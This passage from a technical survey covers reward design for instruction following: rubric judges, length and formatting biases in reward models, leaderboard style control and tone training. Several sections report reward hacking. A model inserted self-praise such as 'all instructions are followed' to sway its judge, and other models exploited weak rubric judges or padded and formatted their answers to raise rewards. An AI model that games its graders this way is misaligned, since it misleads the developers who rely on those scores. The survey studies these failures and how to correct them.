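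Removing the judge hurt performance more than removing the programs. With only the programs, the score on CFBench, which covers a wide range of constraints, fell to 59.0, below the SFT model's 63.0. With only the judge, marking just its own share of the constraints, the CFBench score reached 73.0, but the IFEval score dropped to 76.2. The kind of judge mattered too. Qwen 2.5 72B is larger than QwQ-32B but does not reason at length before answering, and a model trained with it as the judge scored only 76.9 on IFEval.

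VerIF's reward is too coarse to separate the two answers in the vaccine example. The lively answer passes the judge and fails the word count, while the textbook answer does the reverse, so both earn 0.5. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a more recent method that avoids sorting the constraints in advance. The judge marks each item separately and decides whether to run code.

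### Labels from the instruction itself

Reasoning judges are slow, and waiting for the judge's verdicts took about 80% of VerIF's training time. *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reasoning judge with a small classifier trained without a stronger judge or human labels.

One method adds constraints to a request one at a time. The model might first explain how vaccines work, and then explain it again with the added words "for a ten-year-old". The second answer is labelled as meeting the new constraint and the first as failing it. Some of these labels must be wrong, because the first answer can already be simple enough for a ten-year-old. To check the data, three students ranked the answers in 50 groups of five by hand, and their rankings agreed closely with the order the method assumed (0.94, where 1 is identical). The method needs no outside labels,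 but it does rely on GPT-4o to write the constraints.

During reinforcement learning, the classifier scored the constraints that needed judgement, programs scored the rest, and the reward was the average over all constraints. Among models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B improved the most. It gained 6.1 points on AgentIF, which tests instructions given to agents (from 57.4 to 63.5), and 7.3 points on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations (from 21.4 to 28.7). Three other models of that size changed by only −0.3 to 2.5 points on AgentIF and gained only 0.4 to 2.9 on MultiChallenge. The DeepSeek model's score for writing fell from 7.6 to 7.1 out of 10.

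The classifier took 0.3 seconds to grade an answer on five constraints, compared with 37 seconds for QwQ-32B. It agreed less with human rankings than QwQ-32B did, but a 7B model trained with it scored 71.7 on IFEval, close to the 72.5 reached with QwQ-32B. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) rewards an answer for its similarity to an example answer from SFT data, without checking any requirements.

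### Rubrics that people wrote

Checklists written by models can miss what a user meant. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had experts write all 1,645 of the benchmark's prompts and their rubrics. One rubric is for a user revising a list of hikes in the Ozarks. Its seven items include whether each trail name is in a bold, italic and underlined header, whether the hikes run from shortest to longest, and whether the answer has replaced two trails from the previous turn. The answer shown with the rubric meets six items, but its headers are only bold, so it fails under the benchmark's rule.

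The team at Meta also used people's judgements to train Llama 4 Maverick. Annotators wrote thousands of rubrics, which the team used to train one copy of Maverick to write rubrics for new prompts. Annotators also marked whether other models' answers met each requirement and explained why. The team trained a second copy on these verdicts to act as the judge. Its agreement with people, measured by F1 (where 1 is perfect), rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. The reward is therefore learned from human feedback, but this isn't RLHF in the strict sense because the annotators marked separate requirements instead of comparing answers.

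Reinforcement learning with this judge raised Maverick's AdvancedIF score from 51.4 to 58.1 and its MultiChallenge score from 37.4 to 40.3. Its IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9 to 90.0, so a program-checked test would not have shown the improvement.

He and colleagues gave a reward only when an answer met every item. Rewarding the share of items met produced a lower average, 53.6, although it did better on conversations (64.4 against 56.4). On single requests, it lowered the model's score from 60.7 before training to 49.8. The experiment is weak evidence for either rule, because this pattern is strange and the reported average for a mixture of the two rewards, 55.7, does not match its three category scores, which average 52.8.

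Surge AI, which supplied AdvancedIF's prompts and rubrics, has since released a harder set. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes 75 test prompts, with about 21 rubric items each, and another 1,000 prompts for training. In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro met every item on 40.4% of the test prompts, GPT-5.5 on 38.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 on 34.9%. These scores are low partly because the rubrics are long. If failures were independent, a model would need to meet about 96% of individual items to meet every item on 40% of the prompts.

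Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the 1,000 prompts, with an LLM judge checking its responses against the experts' rubrics, raised the share of rubric items the model met on held-out prompts by 15.5 points. The model also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge. The AdvancedIF result is less independent than it appears, because Surge's writers produced both sets of rubrics. Surge also has a commercial interest in showing that expert rubrics work.

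### Conversations, system prompts and conflicts

AdvancedIF scores single requests, conversations and system prompts separately. The table gives the share of answers that met every item, with o3-mini as the judge.

| Model | Single request | Conversation | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 |
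| Llama 4 Maverick | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick after rubric training | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 |

Carrying an instruction through 8 to 11 turns is harder than following it at once, and rubric length does not explain the gap. The conversations average 6.1 items and the single requests 7.4, so a model that was equally reliable on each item would score higher on conversations. System prompts average 9.8 items. If GPT-5 were as reliable on each of those items as it was on single requests, it would score about 83%, but it scored 72.8%. All of these models date from 2025, and their successors may do better.

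Instructions from different sources can also contradict each other. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to discuss only the shop's products, and a customer asks for help with homework. The usual ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, puts system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages. A model's developer can train it to follow this ranking by writing conversations in which a lower-ranked message contradicts a higher-ranked one, and rewarding the answer that would have been right without the lower-ranked message. When the messages are compatible, the reward should go to answers that follow both.

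A checklist can teach the wrong ranking if its items come only from the latest message. In the shop example, the item "Does the answer help with the homework?" would reward the model for breaking the system prompt. A preference label can do the same if the labeler favors the customer's request over the system prompt. AdvancedIF's system-prompt score combines requirements about style, safety and tool use, with no separate figure for conflicts, so GPT-5's 72.8% does not show how often it resolves conflicts correctly.

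### Errors in the judge

All of these rewards depend on the judge's marks, and under an all-or-nothing rule a single wrong mark can change the reward. If a judge is right about each item 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a flawless answer to a seven-item prompt gets its reward only about 70% of the time.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 single items about which a panel of four models had at first disagreed. On the easier items, which the panel settled on a second look, GPT-4o reached 84.4% balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50%). On the harder ones, GPT-4o scored 56.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that had set the labels for the harder items. In a sample, the labels matched people's verdicts only 85% of the time. These figures overstate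 how often judges go wrong in ordinary use, because the benchmark leaves out items on which the panel agreed from the start.

Random errors slow training, but errors that a model can learn to provoke are worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they measured the share of newly credited rubric items that three frontier models all rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as passing an answer that met half of a two-part item or accepting a claim that the answer only implied.

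Some answers contain more obvious attempts to influence the judge. In early training runs by He and colleagues at Meta, Llama 4 Maverick added statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The researchers then trained the judge on human verdicts and added two items to every rubric, one against self-praise and other odd additions, and one against unfinished answers. They say this fully solved the problem, but they offer only qualitative evidence. Viswanathan and colleagues had a similar problem with models that described an answer instead of giving it, so they added a general item requiring the answer to address the request directly.

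A model may also learn the preferences of one particular judge. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model on AdvancedIF's single requests with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, then had GPT-5.4-mini grade new answers. The second judge also rated the trained model higher, but they call the result inconclusive because both the answers and the judge had changed.

### What the rubric leaves out

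Even a judge that applied a rubric perfectly would not enforce a requirement missing from it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but without it they preferred the answers from before training on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

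The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The study did not test this cause directly or have people compare the answers. It also used model-written rubrics for medicine and science, so the damage may be smaller where users state most of their requirements themselves.

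One remedy is to revise the rubric during training as new faults appear, which *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) credits to an earlier system called DR Tulu. Another is to have people look for the unstated requirements first. Mehta and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in that language. A literal rubric would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. Surge's writers therefore read several answers and restate what the user wants before they write any rubric items. They then grade an answer by hand and check that the judge agrees. Next, they edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check whether the judge's verdict changes too. In one check, the judge had failed a poem for alliteration because it contained "his heart", so the writer had to define alliteration more precisely.

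## Formatting and length

This section covers how long a model's answers are, and how much visible structure they have, when the prompt specifies neither. These defaults are separate from the ability to produce a format on request, which programs like those in IFEval can check. A model can follow an instruction to write three bullet points and still answer every casual question with headings and a list.

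In *Beyond "Just Style"*, Lambert asked Tülu 3 70B what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. After SFT, the model answered in four plain paragraphs. After DPO, its answer was roughly twice as long, with two opening paragraphs, a numbered list of five points with bold labels, and bold headings for applications and challenges, each followed by a list. LLM judges, not people, supplied most of the preferences used for DPO, and the developers used a version of DPO that controls for length.

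Lambert is mostly right that the two answers contain similar information, but only the longer one explains the central idea, which is that the method works out a reward from pairwise comparisons. The shorter one just mentions preferences in a list of kinds of feedback.

### What people and judges favour

In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues looked for such preferences in four datasets. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the answers people preferred averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. People and GPT-4 both tended to prefer answers with bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4's preferences were typically stronger, and it also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. Format may not have caused these choices, because better models may simply write longer and more structured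 answers.

The team therefore ran a controlled test. They removed a feature from answers that contained it and had several judges compare the two versions, with 200 pairs per feature. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half. The last three rows are reward models built on Llama 3 8B.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
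|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |

All five judges favored bold text but differed sharply on emojis and links, so a model's habits will depend on which judge is used to train it. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases. That training weakened its preference for bold text and strengthened its preference for lists.

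Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result, which is debatable. A list can be easier to read than the same items run together, and deleting the list markers may leave awkward prose. People's choices on the same pairs are a better standard.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, such as list structure or extra length, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 scored the same kind of pairs. The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, so the majority must have favoured structure in roughly three-quarters of pairs or more. The models preferred the longer version only 60.1% of the time, but agreed with people less often. The reward models therefore mostly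 reproduced a human preference for lists, but part of their preference for length was not shared by people.

How much people like structure varies, though. The two people in Soumik's small test chose markdown only slightly more often than plain prose.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the public preference dataset used to train the four reward models. When only one answer had list structure, that answer was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. This bias is fairly mild, but a reward model that has learned it exactly will score the structured answer about 0.64 higher on every pair that is otherwise equal. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards structure every time, including in the roughly one-third of cases where a labeller would have chosen the other answer.

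Zhang and colleagues tested how little data it takes to make a reward model prefer formatted answers. They started from a dataset of at most 71,600 pairs, removed every example that contained the format being tested, and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51.0%. They then added pairs in which the two answers differed only in format and the label favoured the formatted one. When bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs at most, the preference for bold text rose to 88.0%. The same share of list pairs raised the preference for lists to 77.5%.

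The filtering helped produce this striking result. It removed every other example of bold text, so the added pairs were the only direct evidence about bold text that the model was trained on. In ordinary data, the same 500 pairs would be mixed with many others, some showing the opposite preference.

The team next trained chat models on these rewards. Llama 3 8B Instruct already used bold text and lists heavily, and DPO increased both, even when the reward model was trained on the filtered data. In separate runs, the team compared a single round of DPO with PPO and a repeated form of DPO, both of which keep sampling and scoring new answers from the model. These two methods added more formatting. One round of repeated DPO on 20,000 pairs had about the same effect as ordinary DPO on 60,000. Zhang and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that adding bold text is much easier than improving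 an answer's content, so a model whose new answers keep being scored will learn the easier way to raise its reward.

### How much of the reward is length?

The same thing can happen with length, where the effect is easier to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 7B models with PPO and separated the gain in reward that came from longer answers from the rest. They grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the SFT and PPO models within each group, because length cannot explain an improvement there.

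For example, suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1, both before and after training. If 20% of the SFT model's answers are long and 80% of the PPO model's are, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8. But answers of the same length score no better than before, so the shift toward long answers accounts for the entire gain.

The team also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. LLM judges then compared both kinds of model with the SFT model.

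| Preference data | Average tokens, SFT to PPO | Reward gain not due to length | PPO win rate | Length-only win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (people's choices) | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange (upvotes) | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (generated by a model) | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on an answer's length did about as well as a learned reward model. This is a serious problem for claims of progress that depend on similar win rates, though part of the explanation may be that the judges also favour length.

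The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks. On WebGPT, the only one of the three datasets with direct human comparisons, few SFT and PPO answers had similar lengths, so the comparison within length groups used little data. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the figure was 15%.

The length reward also changed more than the length of answers. On WebGPT, the model trained with it averaged 118 tokens per answer and won 56% of comparisons with the SFT model. The longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty steered the model away from repetition and towards more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the model trained on length alone wrote even longer answers, at 167 tokens, and won 53%.

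The reward models were also weak. The WebGPT reward model predicted 61.5% of people's choices, compared with 55.7% for always guessing the longer answer. It learned very little from most training examples, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, closely followed length. A cue only slightly better than chance can dominate a reward model that has learned little else. Reward models trained on cleaner labels should rely less on length, so these percentages illustrate a possible failure and are not an estimate for all RLHF.

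### Current reward models

Newer reward models are not neutral about length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, four of which were near the top of a public leaderboard. For each school mathematics problem, the researchers prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after. An ideal reward model would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with or without padding.

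The oldest of the five, based on DeBERTa, performed at chance on answers of normal length but often chose the correct answer when it was made longer. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Penalizing padding is reasonable, but the penalty shouldn't outweigh a correct sum.

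On ordinary chat, reward models still show the older bias toward length and formatting. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, selected pairs from recent Arena votes in which people had preferred the shorter answer and it had no more markdown than the other. Five reward models agreed with people on only 20% to 51% of these pairs, and on 33% on average, where chance would be 50%. These figures understate how often the models agree with people overall, because the selection keeps only pairs in which favoring the longer answer is wrong. Even so, a model that ignored length and formatting should not score far below chance.

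These findings are compatible. One of Liu and colleagues' lowest scores, 22.9%, came from a small model in the same Skywork V2 family as three of the models in the mathematics test. Longer chat answers usually contain more content, but rewriting a finished solution at greater length adds nothing to it. A developer can train a model to give padded solutions lower scores while it still gives longer chat answers higher ones.

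### Correcting win rates for length

A benchmark that rewards length gives developers a reason to train models to write longer answers. On the original AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

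They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. With a fixed baseline model, the probability that model $m$ wins on instruction $x$ is

$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + \psi_m \gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's general quality and $\Delta L$ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's. Dividing by $s$, the standard deviation of those differences, puts them on a common scale, and the tanh function limits the effect of extreme differences. The last term accounts for differences in instruction difficulty. After fitting the regression, the researchers set $\Delta L$ to zero, keep the other terms fixed and average the predicted probabilities.

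Take a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If $\phi_m$ is 0.8, length adds $0.8 \times \tanh(1) \approx 0.61$. If the other terms come to −0.2, the predicted win rate is $\sigma(0.41) \approx 60\%$ with length included and $\sigma(-0.2) \approx 45\%$ without it. (The numbers are made up.)

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. On the leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Snorkel's preference-trained Mistral model, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight places. Open models trained with RLHF generally dropped the most, which fits the suspicion that some had gained from the judge's preference for length. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the improvement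 is not conclusive (p = 0.07).

The corrected score is still open to some manipulation. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the length instructions moved one Llama 3 8B model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. The correction also removes part of a real advantage if a longer answer wins because it includes something the user needed.

Longer responses cannot fully explain the gains from preference training, however. Tülu 3 8B's AlpacaEval score nearly tripled after DPO even when corrected for length. Formatting may have contributed to the increase, because the correction does not cover it.

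### Style control and the Llama 4 episode

Chatbot Arena's operators introduced a broader correction, called style control, in August 2024. The Arena already estimated each model's strength from users' votes with the same curve that reward models use. Style control adds differences in style to that regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k c_k d_k\right), \qquad d_k = \frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}$$

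The features $f_k$ are the answer's length in tokens and the number of markdown headings, lists and bold phrases it contains. The operators standardize each $d_k$ before fitting. Because the formula uses relative differences, 600 tokens against 400 counts the same as 300 against 200. The Arena then ranks models by $\theta$ alone, which amounts to comparing them at equal length and formatting. Each style coefficient $c_k$ is the same for all models, unlike AlpacaEval's $\phi_m$.

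Length had by far the largest coefficient. With style held equal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B moved up the leaderboard, while GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini moved down. Style control was an optional view at first, but in 2025 the Arena, by then called LMArena, made it the default for its text leaderboard.

The issue had drawn wide attention in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and advertised an Arena score of 1417, enough for second place, for an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. Meta had released the weights of a different version. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the answers, which showed that the experimental version tended to write long, excitable replies with many emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this model for human preference, and LMArena tightened its own rules for submissions.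 The public version of Maverick later entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

Style control only moved the experimental version from second to fifth, so length, headings, lists and bold text seem to explain a fairly small part of its success. The regression did not include emojis or an enthusiastic manner. The two versions may also have differed in ability, and Meta did not publish how it had trained each of them, so the drop to 32nd does not measure the effect of style alone. The episode is better evidence that a developer can tune one model for voters and release another, which no statistical correction for style will reveal.

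### Corrections in training

The most direct way to correct for length during training is to penalize each token, but this can fail outright. When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty to PPO, the reward stopped improving on two of their three datasets. On the third, RLCD, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but the model won only 44% of comparisons with one trained without the penalty.

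A penalty can also succeed on length and do damage elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO and the reward

$$\tilde R = R - \lambda \frac{n}{100}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $n$ the number of tokens. At the highest setting, $\lambda = 8$, saving 12.5 tokens was worth a full point of reward. The average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of knowledge did not change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer to a factual question, fell from 56% to 41%. The model also became more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty is responsible.

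Lamparth and colleagues describe this as pressure moving from one flaw in the reward to another. Hedges take up tokens, and reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, so a model trained to be brief is likely to drop them. This is a convincing account of the rise in confidence, but it does not by itself explain why the answers became less accurate. The experiment also used only one small model and one reward model.

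Another approach is to balance the preference data so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. This works if the data contain something besides length to learn. Singhal and colleagues got their best result this way. On the Stack Exchange data, the model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the SFT model's 203, and won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. But balancing the WebGPT data left a reward model that was right only 52.6% of the time, and on RLCD the reward still followed length closely.

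Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added examples whose labels went against the exaggerated feature. Across five features, including length and structure, this reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

A reward model can also have two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for the unwanted cue. Chen and colleagues proposed this for length in 2024 in a method called ODIN, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it for formatting. During training, the sum of the two scores is used to predict which answer the labeler preferred. An extra loss penalizes correlation between the quality score and a cue such as the number of list items, and rewards correlation between the other score and that cue. The developer can then use the quality score alone.

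Bold text is so rare that many training batches contain none, which makes the correlation unstable. Grouping the pairs that contained bold text and applying the extra loss only to them mostly solved this problem. The table compares the result with that of deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists, which discarded 57% of the data. Accuracy is averaged over the four parts of RewardBench, a test of reward models, excluding pairs that a format bias could decide.

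| Reward model | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Two heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 85.7% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |

Two heads removed nearly all of the preference without reducing accuracy on this test. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people like lists too, so a score of 53% may now be too low.

Some corrections need no retraining. Fein and colleagues found the average difference between the reward model's internal representations of padded and concise correct answers, then removed that direction from the representation of any new answer. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the edited reward models were used to choose among 64 answers to each prompt, length-controlled win rates improved in four cases out of five. Liu and colleagues similarly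 edited the last layer of their five reward models, choosing which cues to remove for each dataset. Average agreement with people on the difficult Arena pairs rose by 18 points, to about 51%. That is no better than chance, but the models no longer systematically chose the answer people had rejected.

A reward model that passes such tests may still work badly for training a chatbot. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on average. That figure pooled answers to different prompts, whereas training compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five corrected reward models scored shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the length bias they had before the correction. The researchers also surveyed 30 studies of corrections, none of which reported enough to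 rule out that a new bias had replaced the old one. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together.

### The case for a preferred style

Most of this research treats format as a confound. Lambert objects that style is part of how writing conveys information, and that a model people enjoy using is better in a way that matters. He also notes that the style people prefer need not be long. He attributes the very strong Arena results of Meta's earlier Llama 3 Instruct models to answers that were more succinct and clever than their rivals'. But Starling Beta, a 2024 model trained with PPO, became wordier and rose ten places in the Arena.

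The objection is a good one, and the human judgements that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected support it for lists. But a vote after a quick comparison measures appeal and does not establish that readers found what they needed sooner or understood it better. Lambert himself notes that long answers can seem more thorough to people judging quickly. Training for appeal may also weaken other abilities. Lambert quotes the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, who found that DPO improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores. Olmo 3's developers chose a checkpoint with stronger mathematics and coding over those that did best on chat.

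People also prefer different formats, but a single reward model learns the average preference. If 70% of users like lists, a model trained on everyone's votes may give lists to the other 30% too. Those users have to ask for plain prose and rely on the model to keep using it for the rest of the conversation.

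## Tone and personality

Preference labels reward an answer's tone as well as its length and layout. Attitudes that recur across answers amount to a personality, which developers often call character. A model uses its default tone unless a user, or a company building a product on the model, requests another. It may handle its default tone well and requested tones badly, or the reverse. A model that greets everyone cheerfully might still write a stern letter to a landlord when asked, or, when asked to be stern, it might comply for one answer and be cheerful again two turns later.

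### Measuring tone

Researchers measure parts of tone because tone as a whole is too vague to score, and broad labels such as InstructGPT's "suitable for a customer assistant" mix it with content. Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is, and a classifier trained on product reviews can estimate it. Register is the choice of words and grammar that suits a setting, including their formality. Warmth is friendliness and apparent goodwill towards the reader. Directness is how plainly an answer makes its point, especially when it contradicts the user. Hedged and assertive wording also affects tone, but researchers mostly study it as a sign of confidence.

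Some of these measures need no human rater. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, scored warmth with the small language model GPT-2, by comparing how probable it finds the same text after two different openings. In its simplest form, the score is

$$W(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{“The friend said”}) - \log P(y \mid \text{“The stranger said”})$$

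A text that is twice as probable after the first opening scores $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The score reflects how people write to those they are close to, but not whether the reader wants to be addressed that way. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of the field, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky found in 2025 that readers in many settings preferred less human-like text. The review also describes a test of 16 models in English and Czech. Grammatical register varied with the model, the prompt and the language, so a tone measured in English may not carry over to other languages.

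### Training a style from human choices

Some of the earliest experiments with RLHF on language models were about tone. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive or a descriptive style. The model read 32 to 64 tokens of a book and wrote up to 24 more. Labelers hired through Scale AI picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations for the first style, and the most "vividly descriptive" for the second.

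The reward model extended the pairwise formula to four options. If $y_b$ is the continuation the labeler picked, then

$$P(\text{labeler picks } y_b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

PPO then trained the model to maximize this reward, with a KL penalty. Three labelers judged continuations of 1,024 new passages by majority vote. The table gives the win rate of the model trained on 5,000 human choices.

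| Opponent | Positive style | Descriptive style |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 88% | 86% |
| Trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |
| Trained on 5,000 choices, collected as training went on | 50% | 48% |
| Trained on a review classifier's score | 77% | not tested |

The 77% result compares two models trained by reinforcement learning with different rewards. The paper describes the losing model as fine-tuned to a "supervised sentiment network", which is easy to mistake for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The network was a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive from negative, and its score served as the reward. The reward based on human choices did better, probably because the language of a five-star review is a poor guide to happiness in a story. The experiment did not include a model trained to imitate positive or descriptive continuations,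 so it does not show how well SFT would have done.

These results took surprisingly little data, given how noisy the labels were. On the sentiment task, two labelers picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers agreed with each other 62% of the time. Using four times as many labels brought no clear improvement, perhaps because GPT-2 already represented sentiment well and training only had to make use of that. But the evaluators came from the same source as the training labelers, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that the win rates show only that the model fitted those labelers' judgments.

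The labelers judged only style, and the team relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When the researchers removed the penalty from a run that used the review classifier, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily". In another run, a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The model kept writing fluent English, but training now rewarded the text labelers liked least. Labelers had instructions to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

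### Tone as a setting

Training on a single reward gives every user the same default style, while attribute-conditioned training lets users adjust individual traits. In SteerLM, which Nvidia published in 2023, people rate answers on several traits. HelpSteer, a dataset made for this purpose, has ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A second model learns to predict these ratings and labels more answers. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the language model on each answer, with the answer's ratings in the prompt.

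A user who wants a brief answer sets verbosity low. Human ratings supply the training signal, but this is not preference training. The loss does not penalize low ratings, so the model also learns from poor answers, as examples of what a low rating looks like. The settings are only as independent of each other as the ratings in the data. If few answers are rated both very helpful and very brief, the model has little training data for that combination. HelpSteer's traits do not include warmth or formality, though two of them, complexity and verbosity, affect how an answer sounds.

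Most people set the tone by describing it in the prompt. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), most models scored fairly high on matching an assigned persona's register and keeping the style consistent across turns, but they usually scored lower on reflecting the persona's perspective. A model told to be a sceptical accountant might write drily without ever doubting the figures. Adding a persona improved most models' overall task scores but consistently lowered accuracy on instructions that a program can check, so a request for a tone seems to compete with the other instructions in the prompt.

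It can also change the quality of the content in directions that are hard to predict. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. As the prompts asked for more warmth, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 91.5% to 84.6%. A prompt that asked for warmth in every answer lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 73.2% to 62.0%, while one that reserved warmth for emotional messages gave the best TriviaQA score. With Llama, the prompt for warmth everywhere raised mathematics accuracy from 39.0% to 64.6% but lowered the medical reasoning score from 43.4% to 21.7%. The researchers suspect that the long prompt happened to help Llama reason through the mathematics. If so, some of the apparent effect of tone comes from the prompt being more detailed.

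### From a written character to training data

Developers now often write down the character they want before they train a model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company starts from principles in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and uses feedback from ChatGPT users to teach the models to apply them. A later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the rewards take into account whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to it that focused on personality and helpfulness.

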